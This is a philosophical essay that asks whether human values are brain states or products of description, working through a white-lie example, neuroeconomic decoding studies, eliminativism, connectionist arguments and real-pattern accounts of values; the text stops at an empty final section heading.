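# Do human values correspond to brain states, or are they products of narrative and description?

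## What it would mean for a value to be a brain state

People explain one another's actions by citing what they value, prefer, want and aim at. A man gives up a well-paid job because he values time with his children, and a shopper takes the pears because she prefers them to the apples. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. It works well enough in daily life, but it doesn't settle what words like "value" refer to. A value might be a state of the brain, much as blood pressure is a state of the circulation, or it might be a way of summing up what a person does and says, with no single inner state behind it. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values needs to know what there is to copy.

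### Six words and one white lie

Suppose Ruth says she values honesty. She also wants people to like her. A friend gives her the manuscript of his first novel. She finds it dull, but when he asks what she thought, she tells him she loved it. At least six terms apply to this episode.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal value | A lasting standard that a person endorses across situations | Honesty |
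| Preference | A person's ranking of one option above another | The lie above the hurtful truth |
| Desire | A state of wanting something, which disposes a person to pursue it | Wanting people to like her |
| Goal | An outcome that an agent represents and adjusts its actions to reach | Her friend going home happy |
| Subjective value | The worth of an option to a chooser, as estimated from choices | A higher figure for the lie than for the truth |
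| Reward | In learning theory, the signal of how good an outcome was | Whatever registers in her brain when he smiles |

Personal values are the most general of these. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) describes them as beliefs closely tied to feeling that concern desirable goals and serve as standards for judging acts and people. Honesty is one of his examples of a value that applies across situations, including work, sport and politics, and with both friends and strangers. He places "honest" under benevolence, the care for people one meets often, and "politeness" under conformity, the restraint of impulses likely to upset others. He says that almost any act involves several values, and that the trade-off among them guides what a person does.

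Ruth can therefore value honesty and still lie to her friend, so no single act can show whether she holds the value. An observer would need to watch her conduct over a long period or ask her. Schwartz's best-known survey relies on self-report, with respondents rating items as "guiding principles in your life". He also holds that people put the requirements of living together into language, as specific values, so that they can communicate about them. That leaves some room for the idea that values are partly products of description, although Schwartz treats them as deep-rooted motivations.

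The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. This is still ambiguous. Hausman (2012) points out in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that we often find out what people prefer by asking which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. Ruth's answers to these questions could differ, since she chose the lie but would have liked to speak freely, and may well think that candour would have done more for his writing. She also has preferences about matters she cannot choose, such as preferring that the novel had been good. Philosophers use such cases to argue against the view that preferences are nothing more than choices.

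Ruth's wish for people to like her is a desire, and she can have it without endorsing it, or even while ashamed of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the most widely held theory, that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Ruth keeps this disposition while she sleeps. Her goal in the conversation is narrower and guides each remark: if her friend looks doubtful, she adds a compliment about the third chapter, and if he beams, she stops. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire* similarly separates desires that involve feeling from goal states, and argues that many philosophers confuse the two.

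Subjective value is a concept from neuroeconomics, the field that studies how brains make economic choices. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, define it as a hypothesised single number for the worth of an item or outcome, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods. The number is cardinal, meaning that each option has a value of its own and not just a rank relative to the other options. Researchers infer it from what people choose or how much they will pay. But consistent choices do not guarantee that such a number exists. A person who follows a rule of thumb may reliably choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. To fit those choices, the numbers would have to satisfy *v*(A) > *v*(B) > *v*(C) > *v*(A), which is impossible.

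"Value" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward. There *R* stands for the reward from a single event and *V* for the expected sum of all future rewards. For Ruth, *R* would include only her friend's smile, while *V* would also include the day he finds out. Hayden and Niv's subjective value is the worth of a single item or event, so it is closer to *R* than to *V*.

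These distinctions matter for interpreting the evidence. If a monkey's neuron fires faster when the juice on offer is better, that is evidence about subjective value, but it leaves open whether honesty has any counterpart in Ruth's brain.

### Five possible answers

Suppose that Ruth does value honesty, white lies notwithstanding. Her valuing it could be any of the following.

- It is one type of brain state, which everyone who values honesty shares.
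- It is a functional role, a job in guiding judgement and action, which different brain states can fill in different people.
- It is a pattern in her behaviour over time, which may be real, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues of such patterns, even if no single brain state carries it.
- It is a useful fiction, which helps other people to deal with her and need not be literally true.
- It does not exist, which is what the philosopher Paul Churchland concludes about beliefs and desires.

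The literature on desire includes detailed versions of the brain-state answer. Carolyn Morillo identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Timothy Schroeder focuses on the same system but concludes that a desire is a mechanism of reward-based learning, with pleasure as one of its effects. They agree on which brain structure underlies action and pleasure, so their disagreement is only partly about anatomy. Much of it is about which of desire's familiar effects are part of what desire is. Schroeder has to accept, for example, that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it represented things and learned in the right way, and a brain scan cannot settle whether that result is acceptable.

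Defenders of the functional answer define the state by what it does. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes one such account, in which desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, regardless of how it feels. Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. Many treat them as summaries of choice patterns rather than as causes, while Hausman replies that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. Don Ross takes a position between the two, holding that preferences are real to the extent that explanation and prediction require them.

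The answer may differ across the six terms. Thirst could be a type of brain state and honesty a pattern of behavior, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

### Spread out does not mean absent

Neuroscientists rarely think of a representation as confined to one place, so honesty could be in the brain without anyone being able to point to where it is. Many work with population codes, in which a pattern of activity across a number of neurons carries the information. Each cell responds to a range of inputs, so only the joint response identifies the input. Researchers whose replies appear in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* also did not tie representation to a particular scale. One of them wrote that representations can occur in single cells, in small networks or across the entire brain.

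Neuroscientists had identified a small patch of the temporal lobe as a specialised face area. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes how James Haxby and colleagues later left that patch out of their analysis and could still tell from the surrounding activity when people were looking at faces. Failing to find an honesty neuron or an honesty area would therefore prove very little about whether honesty is a brain state.

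Finding reward-related neural responses in many brain regions also proves little. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that these regions include primary visual cortex. Some of the responses may belong to separate decision systems, and others may only reflect the extra attention that a valuable object attracts.

### Four tests

Researchers have four main tools for investigating further. Single-neuron recording uses a fine electrode to detect the firing of individual cells. Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. Lesion studies compare people or animals that have damage to a brain region with those that don't. Stimulation studies activate or disrupt neurons, for instance with an electric current, to see how behaviour changes.

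Most research on value in the brain concerns two regions. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eyes, and its neurons are the ones researchers most often credit with encoding subjective value. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies next to it on the midline, and its activity in human brain scans tracks subjective value. The border between them is loose enough that, according to Stott and Redish, some papers use the two names interchangeably. Researchers still dispute whether either region places different kinds of goods on a single scale, as the "common currency" hypothesis holds.

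The **readout test** is whether researchers can read the state from neural activity. In a typical scanning study, they record activity under two conditions, select a brain region, train a classifier (a program that learns to sort patterns) on part of the data, and test whether it sorts the rest better than chance. Ritchie and colleagues argue that success does not show that the brain represents whatever the classifier detected, because researchers seldom know which information the classifier used. They call the mistaken inference the decoder's dictum. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where researchers understand well how cells code the orientation of lines. Classifiers can recover orientation from scans of this area even though each measured block of tissue is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for it. The classifiers may be using irregularities in how the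 scan samples the tissue, or responses to the edges of the picture. Similarly, a program that separated Ruth's lies from her honest answers might be sorting them by mental effort.

The **transfer test** is stricter because it requires the reading to carry over to new goods and contexts. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) describes training a classifier on data from one context and testing it on data from another. Success suggests that the brain region carries information common to both. A reading of Ruth's honesty that worked for conversations with friends should also work for her tax return. Hayden and Niv propose an arithmetical version for subjective value. If neurons encode value itself, their response to a new pairing of two signs that each predict 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single sign that predicts 0.2 ml.

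In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) ran a related experiment in which 14 people each completed more than 900 trials in the scanner. The participants first bid for snacks and small consumer goods, singly and in pairs. In several prefrontal regions, a decoder trained on single items could predict the values of pairs, and vice versa. In the vmPFC and OFC, prediction from single items to pairs succeeded, but prediction in the other direction did not reach significance. Activity in the vmPFC also fitted the bids better once the researchers had rescaled them separately for single items and pairs, so a four-dollar snack and a four-dollar pair need not produce the same response. These results show some transfer between single items and pairs, but not one fixed scale for everything. They also concern codes within individual brains, whereas the claim that valuing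 is a single type of brain state would require the same code in different people.

The **intervention test** is whether changing the state changes choice as predicted. Weakening whatever underlies Ruth's honesty should make her lie more often, to the tax office as well as to friends, and should not simply make her careless or slow. The prediction has to be specific, because rival theories can predict the same change. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews experiments in which monkeys learn which objects go with which foods and then eat their fill of their favourite food. Healthy monkeys usually switch to objects that go with the other food. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) typically keep choosing the old favourite, even though they learned the original pairings as well as the healthy ones did. Supporters of the value theory can say that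 the damage prevents the monkeys from updating value. But the behaviour also fits a rival theory, on which the OFC represents the structure of the task and value is only one component of that structure. The lesion shows that the region matters for this kind of choice, but it doesn't settle what the region's neurons represent.

Finally, to pass the **added-explanation test**, a brain state must explain something that the record of past choices does not. Hayden and Niv describe a problem with meeting this requirement. If neurons' firing matched a person's choices perfectly, researchers could not tell whether the neurons encoded value or preference, and the choices alone would be just as informative. If the firing and the choices diverged, researchers would need an independent measure of value to say that the neurons showed the true value, and there is none.

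One partial solution is to use brain activity to predict something that the choices miss. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, a structure that responds to reward, predicted each person's own decisions. Only the accumbens activity also forecast how the projects fared online weeks later. In two further experiments, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, found that the accuracy of forecasts from behaviour depended on how well the sample represented the market, whereas forecasts from brain activity remained significant either way.

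So a brain measurement can contain information that the same people's choices do not. The researchers attribute this to early, shared emotional responses, which differ from a scale of value and even more from a standard like honesty. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a measurement that predicted her conduct in a situation where her past behavior gave no guide.

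## The argument that beliefs and desires do not exist

The most radical of the five answers is that there is no such thing as Ruth's valuing honesty. Philosophers call this kind of view eliminativism, and its best-known defence is Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Churchland argues that beliefs, desires and the other propositional attitudes belong to a false theory, which a finished neuroscience will replace. He doesn't discuss personal values separately, but valuing honesty seems to involve wanting to be honest and believing that one should be. If beliefs and desires don't exist, it would be hard to maintain that Ruth's valuing honesty does.

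He argues that folk psychology is a theory, that it is a bad one, and that theories that are bad in this way are replaced by theories that contain nothing the old terms refer to. Critics have disputed all three claims.

### Is folk psychology a theory?

People predict one another's actions remarkably well, and Churchland holds that prediction and explanation need laws, if only rough ones. One law he gives is that if a person fears that something is so, she wants it not to be so. The law that matters most here links desire to action: if a person wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, then she brings about *q* unless she has conflicting desires or a better plan. Ruth wants her friend to go home happy, believes that praising the novel will make that happen, and is able to praise it, so she does.

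These laws have the same form as laws in physics. "Has a mass of *n*" needs a number to complete it, and "desires that *p*" needs a proposition. Physical laws rely on arithmetical relations between the numbers, and folk-psychological laws rely on logical relations between the propositions. On this account, Ruth's friend posits her desires to explain what she does and never observes them. Ruth is in no better position, because introspection is only a learned habit of applying the theory to one's own case. Her certainty that she has desires could be as mistaken as people's former certainty that the heavens turned around them once a day.

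Some critics deny that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle argue that it was never a quasi-scientific attempt to find the hidden causes of behaviour, and that people also use it to warn, promise and congratulate. Simulation theorists, such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, say that we predict what other people will do by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, add that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean a body of information in the head that people use to predict behaviour, or the account of the mind implicit in how they talk. On some readings, folk psychology makes no claims and so cannot be false.

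The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives what is probably the best reply, which is that eliminativists don't need the first premise. They need only say that our concept of a desire sets some requirements, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Cherubs don't belong to any quasi-scientific theory either, and that is no reason to think they might exist. This reply preserves the conclusion, but the eliminativist now has to say what the concept of a desire requires, and people disagree about that much more than they do about what a cherub is.

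Another objection is that folk psychology describes how a rational person should think, so human lapses don't count against it. Churchland answers that a law doesn't become a norm by relying on logical relations, any more than the gas law does by relying on arithmetic. Some laws of folk psychology also describe patterns that nobody admires, such as people being devastated when their dearest wish doesn't come true.

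### Is it a bad theory?

The first of Churchland's three objections to folk psychology is that it leaves most of mental life unexplained. He lists mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, visual illusions, memory, and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run. Learning is the worst case, because if it consists of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, it's hard to see how infants and animals learn anything, or how anyone learns to handle propositional attitudes to begin with.

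The second charge is stagnation. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to explain only humans and the higher animals this way. Even there, he says, we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did.

The third problem, which Churchland thinks is the most damaging, is isolation. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience increasingly fit together into a single account of what humans are and how they behave. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and he sees no sign that they will get one.

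Horgan and Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. This seems right about much of Churchland's list. People cite a fielder's desires to explain why he ran for the ball, not how he caught it. Horgan and Woodward, among others, also dispute the charge that folk psychology has stagnated, arguing that it has led to productive research in scientific psychology.

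Jerry Fodor and Patricia Kitcher go further and argue that the best explanation of folk psychology's success in predicting behavior is that it is roughly true and people really do have beliefs and desires. If Ruth says that she wants to see a film and will be outside the cinema at eight, she will very probably be there, and it would take a great deal of physiology to make the same prediction. Paul and Patricia Churchland, both eliminativists, reply that well-loved theories often look more successful than they are, because people discount the failures until they have an alternative. Vitalists, for example, were confident that a special vital force explained life.

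That reply weakens the argument from success but doesn't refute it, because Ruth's arrival at eight doesn't depend on generous interpretation. Still, the success shows that attributions of desire track something reliable about people, which could be a regularity in their conduct rather than an inner state of the kind the folk laws describe.

Churchland concluded in 1981 that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, which is a weaker claim than his critics sometimes suggest. He said that the evidence didn't yet support anything stronger.

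### Replaced or reduced?

A theory can be wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but astronomers who accepted Copernicus's theory still believed in planets. Scientists also kept the concept of temperature after discovering that it is the average kinetic energy of molecules. But chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, did not exist, rather than identifying it with oxygen. Churchland expects desire to be rejected as phlogiston was. His other comparisons are alchemy at the rise of modern chemistry, Aristotle's cosmology at the rise of classical mechanics, and vitalism at the rise of organic chemistry.

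Functionalists can answer that if a desire is a functional role that different brain states can fill, no discovery about neurons can show that desires do not exist.

Churchland responds by imagining an alchemist who uses the same defence. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. An alchemist could have answered the new chemistry by claiming that "ensouled by mercury" names a functional state, defined by the disposition to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other substances in certain ways. Many materials could be in that state, so no facts about atoms could refute the theory. The same argument would save the theories of phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine. Churchland concludes that the defence fails because it would work for every bad theory.

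Churchland is right that calling a state functional doesn't guarantee that anything is ever in that state. But his story about alchemy doesn't show that desires are as unreal as alchemical spirits. David Lewis's account of psychological terms suggests that we can find out whether desires exist by gathering the platitudes about what desires do and asking whether anything comes close to doing all of it. If something does, desires exist, whatever they are made of. Churchland allows that the right account of cognition may be a functional one, and denies only that it will look much like folk psychology.

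He also sketches what might replace it. In one scenario, a person's state at any moment is a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions, and the sentences she would sincerely assert are one-dimensional projections of it, like the shadows in Plato's cave. "I value honesty" would then leave out most of Ruth's state but still carry information about it. This makes it odd to say that the value does not exist, and it brings the view closer to the idea that values are products of description.

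### Does the view refute itself?

Lynne Rudder Baker and others have argued that nobody can consistently assert eliminativism, because to assert something sincerely is to believe it. An eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs would therefore have a belief.

Paul Churchland borrows his answer from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, a defender of vital spirit could have argued that anyone who denied its existence must lack it, and must therefore be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. The argument fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit, which is the point in dispute. Baker's argument likewise assumes that assertion requires belief, whereas an eliminativist expects a different account of assertion.

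Paul Boghossian gives a subtler version of this objection. He argues that the reasons for denying that mental states have content, or are about anything, apply equally to sentences. If those reasons are good, sentences have no truth conditions either, and the eliminativist can no longer call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that an eliminativist could reject truth-conditional accounts of language and look for another kind. They accept that this makes eliminativism implausible, but not that it makes it incoherent. The objection therefore makes eliminativism harder to accept but does not show that it is wrong.

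### Stich's case against belief

Stephen Stich reached a related conclusion in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Churchland mainly objects that folk psychology doesn't fit neuroscience. Stich argued that it doesn't fit cognitive psychology either, even the kind that compares the mind to a computer, which many philosophers had expected to show that beliefs exist.

Ordinarily we count two people as having the same belief if their beliefs are about the same thing and represent it in the same way. Stich objected that this way of sorting beliefs is vague, ignores differences that affect what people go on to think and do, and breaks down for very young children and people with serious mental illness. Suppose Ruth's three-year-old niece says that lying is naughty but cannot tell a lie from a mistake. There may be no good answer to whether she has the belief that Ruth expresses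 with the same words. Stich proposed that psychologists classify mental states by their form and their causal relations, much as a computer handles symbols by their shape, and leave aside what the states are about.

Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that there are no beliefs. Stich recognised that chairs and articles of clothing exist even though science has no use for those categories. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about weeds. Botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what gardeners dislike, but it would be silly to deny that weeds exist.

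### One network, sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to close this gap by describing a system that has no states resembling beliefs. They first argued that folk psychology requires propositional attitudes to be separate states, each with a meaning and able to cause behaviour or further attitudes. They called this combination of properties propositional modularity.

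Their first illustration concerns desire. Alice wants to send some emails, which she can do from her office, and she also wants to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. She goes to the office. Either desire could have caused her to go, or both could, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which did. She may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though she also wanted to send the emails. Their second illustration makes the same point about belief. Inspector Clouseau has two separate reasons to conclude that the butler is lying, one about a closed hotel and the other about a cancelled train, and he may have used only one of them.

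Older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, so a modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others, or check which ones a search activated.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 sentences as strings of ones and zeros. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified some new sentences correctly, with a high output for "Cats have legs" and a low output for "Cats have scales".

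The network stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any one part. Each answer depends on many connections, each of which also contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs' fur, as opposed to the information about cats' paws, played a part in a particular response.

They next trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. Here the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence. Both networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, yet they share no feature describable in terms of units and connections that would distinguish them from networks that don't model that belief. If brains are like this, the people who share a belief are not a natural group for psychology.

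The argument is explicitly conditional. If models like these correctly describe the psychology of human memory, and not just its neural implementation, then there are no propositional attitudes. Readers who find this conclusion absurd can take that as evidence against the models.

Some critics doubted that such networks could store thousands of propositions. Large language models have since removed that doubt, although this doesn't show that human memory works the same way. A more serious objection is that the networks may store propositions separately after all, in a form nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues admit that this would seriously undermine their case, but say the burden is on critics to find such a form. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel later argued that a sophisticated enough analysis can identify which stored information played a causal role.

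Others suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity across the hidden units when the network processes the sentence. But that pattern lasts only as long as the input does, while people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough, but all the network's dispositions depend on the same connections, so none of them can be causally active while the others are inactive.

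Andy Clark proposed a simpler test, which needs no separate parts. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but her belief that cats have fur made no difference. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), replies that the test fails when a second belief could have led to the same result. If Clouseau had not thought of the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train caused nothing. Ruth's lie raises the same problem, since she wanted both to spare her friend and to be liked, and either desire might have been enough.

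The other way to resist the argument is to defend separate states directly. Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis holds that thinking uses sentence-like representations in the brain, built from parts that recombine as words do. Patricia Churchland objected that nothing in the brain looks like a sentence. Zenon Pylyshyn answered that nothing in a computer's circuitry looks like a line of code either, and that neurons are the wrong level to search. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum have more recently revived the hypothesis, arguing that findings across the cognitive sciences favour discrete representations with this kind of structure. If they are right, the condition in the 1990 argument does not hold for at least part of human thought.

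Daniel Dennett thinks both sides attribute too much to folk psychology. In his view, it never implied that there are sentences in the head, so refuting Fodor would not refute it. His own account treats beliefs as patterns in behaviour and so avoids the dispute about storage.

### Stich changes his mind

By 1991 Stich had come to doubt the argument's final step, which goes from "folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". That step requires a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word refer to something, and the two leading theories give opposite results.

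On a simple description theory, a word refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what people say about it. A few serious mistakes about belief would then mean that beliefs don't exist. Most of the entities in current science wouldn't exist either, since every theory probably contains some errors. On a causal-historical theory, a word refers to whatever it was originally attached to, however wrong people have been about it since. William Lycan uses this theory to argue that beliefs could lack most of the properties we attribute to them and still exist. But then it is unclear why phlogiston doesn't exist too, as a misdescribed form of oxygen.

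With Ramsey and Garon, Stich had assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between, but he later argued that there may be no truth about the matter. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and when Stich asked people to imagine a theory going wrong in one respect after another, most of them stopped having clear intuitions about whether its terms still referred to anything. So if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists say, the question whether "belief" refers to anything may have no answer. Stich doubts that an answer would matter anyway, because the relation we call reference is only one of many possible ways of pairing words with things, and it differs from the others mainly in that it happens to fit our intuitions.

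Stich admits that he lacks the data to establish his claim about intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody needs a finished theory of reference to know that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. Some terms clearly refer to nothing and others clearly refer to something, and the dispute is over which group "desire" is closer to. Ramsey and colleagues had already called such decisions a judgment call in 1990. So two people could agree on every fact about Ruth's brain and still disagree about whether she has desires.

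### How far the argument reaches

Most of this literature is about belief. Ramsey and colleagues say their argument extends straightforwardly to the other attitudes, but their network only sorts sentences into true and false, and nothing in it corresponds to wanting. Churchland's list of failures also leans towards perception, memory and learning. He includes a law about desire but doesn't show that it is false.

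Desire may be more likely than belief to survive. Schroeder's theory identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, which neuroscientists already study. If the theory is even roughly right, science will explain desire in physical terms and keep the concept, as it did with temperature. Subjective value and reward are technical terms from recent and productive research, so the charge that folk psychology has stagnated for twenty-five centuries doesn't apply to them. Whether they survive depends on experimental results.

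Personal values place fewer requirements on the brain than beliefs do, at least on the point that the 1990 argument exploits. People ordinarily assume there is a definite answer to which desire made Alice go to the office. It is less clear that they assume this about values. If Ruth's honesty and kindness always acted together in her brain, that would not contradict Schwartz's view that acts are trade-offs among values. A brain that stored everything in the same connections would not be evidence against values of that sort.

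In *Arguing For Eliminativism* (2005), José Luis Bermúdez observes that common sense and scientific psychology give very different accounts of the "springs of action". He finds Churchland's official arguments unsatisfactory and recommends that eliminativists show by experiment that the representations driving behaviour are far more fine-grained than anything folk concepts can express.

One of his examples is the hypothesis that humans have two visual systems, one for recognising objects and another for guiding movement. When Ruth reaches for her cup, the second may set her grip using details of the cup's shape and position that she couldn't put into words. Another example is social psychology research on how far situations control what people do. If small features of the setting, which Ruth would never mention, largely determined whether she lied, her honesty and her wish to be liked would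 explain much less than she supposes.

Of the two examples, the research on situations is the stronger challenge to explanations that cite beliefs and desires. The details of Ruth's grip explain how she picks up the cup, but she may still have picked it up because she wanted tea. A coarse explanation can be true alongside a finer one, just as "the bridge collapsed because the lorry was too heavy" can be true alongside a full account of the stresses in the steel. The research on situations, however, offers a rival explanation of why she lied at all. The strength of this challenge depends on how strong and general the effects of situations are, and on how often people confabulate, giving sincere but false explanations of what they did.

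Even after a strong result of that kind, honesty might be a category like weeds. Different brain states could still incline Ruth to tell the truth, one when she talks to friends and another when she fills in her tax return, without sharing anything a neuroscientist would want to name. "Honesty" would then be a poor category for brain science, but her friends could still use it to decide whether to trust her.

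## Views on which values are real patterns or useful fictions

Ruth's friends could use the word "honest" to decide when to trust her only if her behavior followed some pattern. Several philosophers think that talk of beliefs and desires only has to capture patterns like this, whatever in the brain produces them. They disagree about whether such patterns are enough to make beliefs and desires real. Most of them write about belief, but their accounts extend naturally to values.

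### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett calls the everyday way of predicting people the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as rational, works out what it believes and wants, and expects it to do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. People take the stance towards a chess computer when they assume that it knows the rules and is trying to win. They could instead predict its moves from its program, or from the physics of its circuits, with fewer errors but far more work. The stance saves just as much work with people, for example in predicting that Ruth will be outside the cinema at eight.

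In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks what these predictions track. He borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett says a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He illustrates this with a grid of 900 dots printed as five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. The description "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…" takes far fewer than 900 bits. As more dots are flipped, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the full grid.

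The same test works for preferences. Suppose an observer offers Ruth choices between apples, pears, plums, figs and grapes. Five fruits make ten pairs, and he offers her each pair ten times in an order fixed in advance. Each choice takes one bit to record, so the full list takes 100 bits. He could instead write down a ranking of the fruits and list the choices that went against it. There are 120 possible rankings, so specifying one takes log₂ 120, or about 7 bits. Recording the number of exceptions, from 0 to 100, takes about 7 more. If there were 8 exceptions, they could be any of roughly 186 billion sets of eight choices, so identifying them would take about 37 more bits.

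| What the observer records | Bits with 8 exceptions | Bits with 40 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking | 7 | 7 |
| The number of exceptions | 7 | 7 |
| Which choices were exceptions | 37 | 93 |
| Total | 51 | 107 |
| Every choice, one by one | 100 | 100 |

With 8 exceptions, the ranking is a real pattern because it cuts the record almost in half. It stops shortening the record at 32 exceptions, and with 40 it makes the record longer, so it no longer counts as a real pattern. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would typically depart from even her best-fitting ranking about 40 times.

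This calculation doesn't require a ranking in Ruth's brain. Fodor thinks there would have to be something like one. He holds that a pattern in behaviour is evidence of real beliefs only if the same pattern exists more cleanly in the brain, and other processes add the noise. Dennett replies that order can also emerge from many small processes, none of which contains the rule. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. He also accepts Churchland's idea that what people say about their beliefs is a simplified projection of a more complex state.

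This makes values partly products of description, but not inventions. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only for the observer. Dennett answers that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by using those patterns to predict what will happen and betting on it.

The sum would be much harder to do for honesty than for fruit. Nobody has a full record of Ruth's conduct, and observers would first have to agree on what counts as a lie. Her friends' success in predicting what she does is some evidence that the word "honest" would shorten the record, but it doesn't show by how much.

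### Values as what rewards depict

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell apply the idea of compression to the reward signals a person's brain receives. They first imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists anywhere, but viewers can predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and they can discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that the images are easier to predict and compress as views of a single object. They argue that Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, and so are a person's values, which are the consistent valuation that her reward signals would compress into.

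On this account, Ruth's values are distinct from what she believes about them, what she says and what she chooses. She might think she wants power even if it harms other people, and then feel unexpectedly squeamish when she has to hurt a colleague to get it. If she would have felt that way all along, she has learned something about her values. Her values would change if her rewards followed a different pattern after she had children.

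One commenter on the post raised the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then find it rewarding. The commenter suggested that it is more illuminating to say the rats valued a healthy balance throughout than to say their values reversed. The reply was that this depends on which description compresses the rewards better.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their claim is empirical, but they offer no measurements to support it. If human reward signals don't compress in this way, sceptics are right that there are no values behind them. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the brain has a reward stream distinct enough to serve as the screen.

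Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth and Lorell's treatment of drugs. They say that a person who feels a drug rush will conclude that something is interfering with her rewards, much as a viewer whose screen turns half blue will blame the television. Byrnes points out that some people say they love the drug. He explains the difference by the self-model, the brain's picture of the person it belongs to. A thing can seem good or bad, and the idea of oneself pursuing it can separately seem good or bad. When the idea of pursuing it seems good, people say "I want this" and may count it among their values. When the thing attracts them but the idea of pursuing it repels them, they describe an urge that comes from outside themselves.

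He also gives the example of someone who takes an allergy pill that makes her sleepy. She may at first resist the sleepiness as a side effect, then decide that she is just tired and wants to go to bed. The pill has the same effect throughout, but at some point she starts to treat the wish for sleep as her own.

One reply was that this is mostly compatible with the original account. A person's model of the world includes herself, so if the drug and the idea of taking it produce different rewards, she will estimate a different value for each. That explains how the two evaluations can coexist, but not which rewards count as interference. Wentworth and Lorell treat pregnancy as changing a person's values and a drug as distorting the evidence about them, although both act on the brain chemically. There is no real squirgle we could check to see whether the picture or the television has changed.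 If Byrnes is right, people often decide by asking what sort of person they want to be.

### Useful fictions

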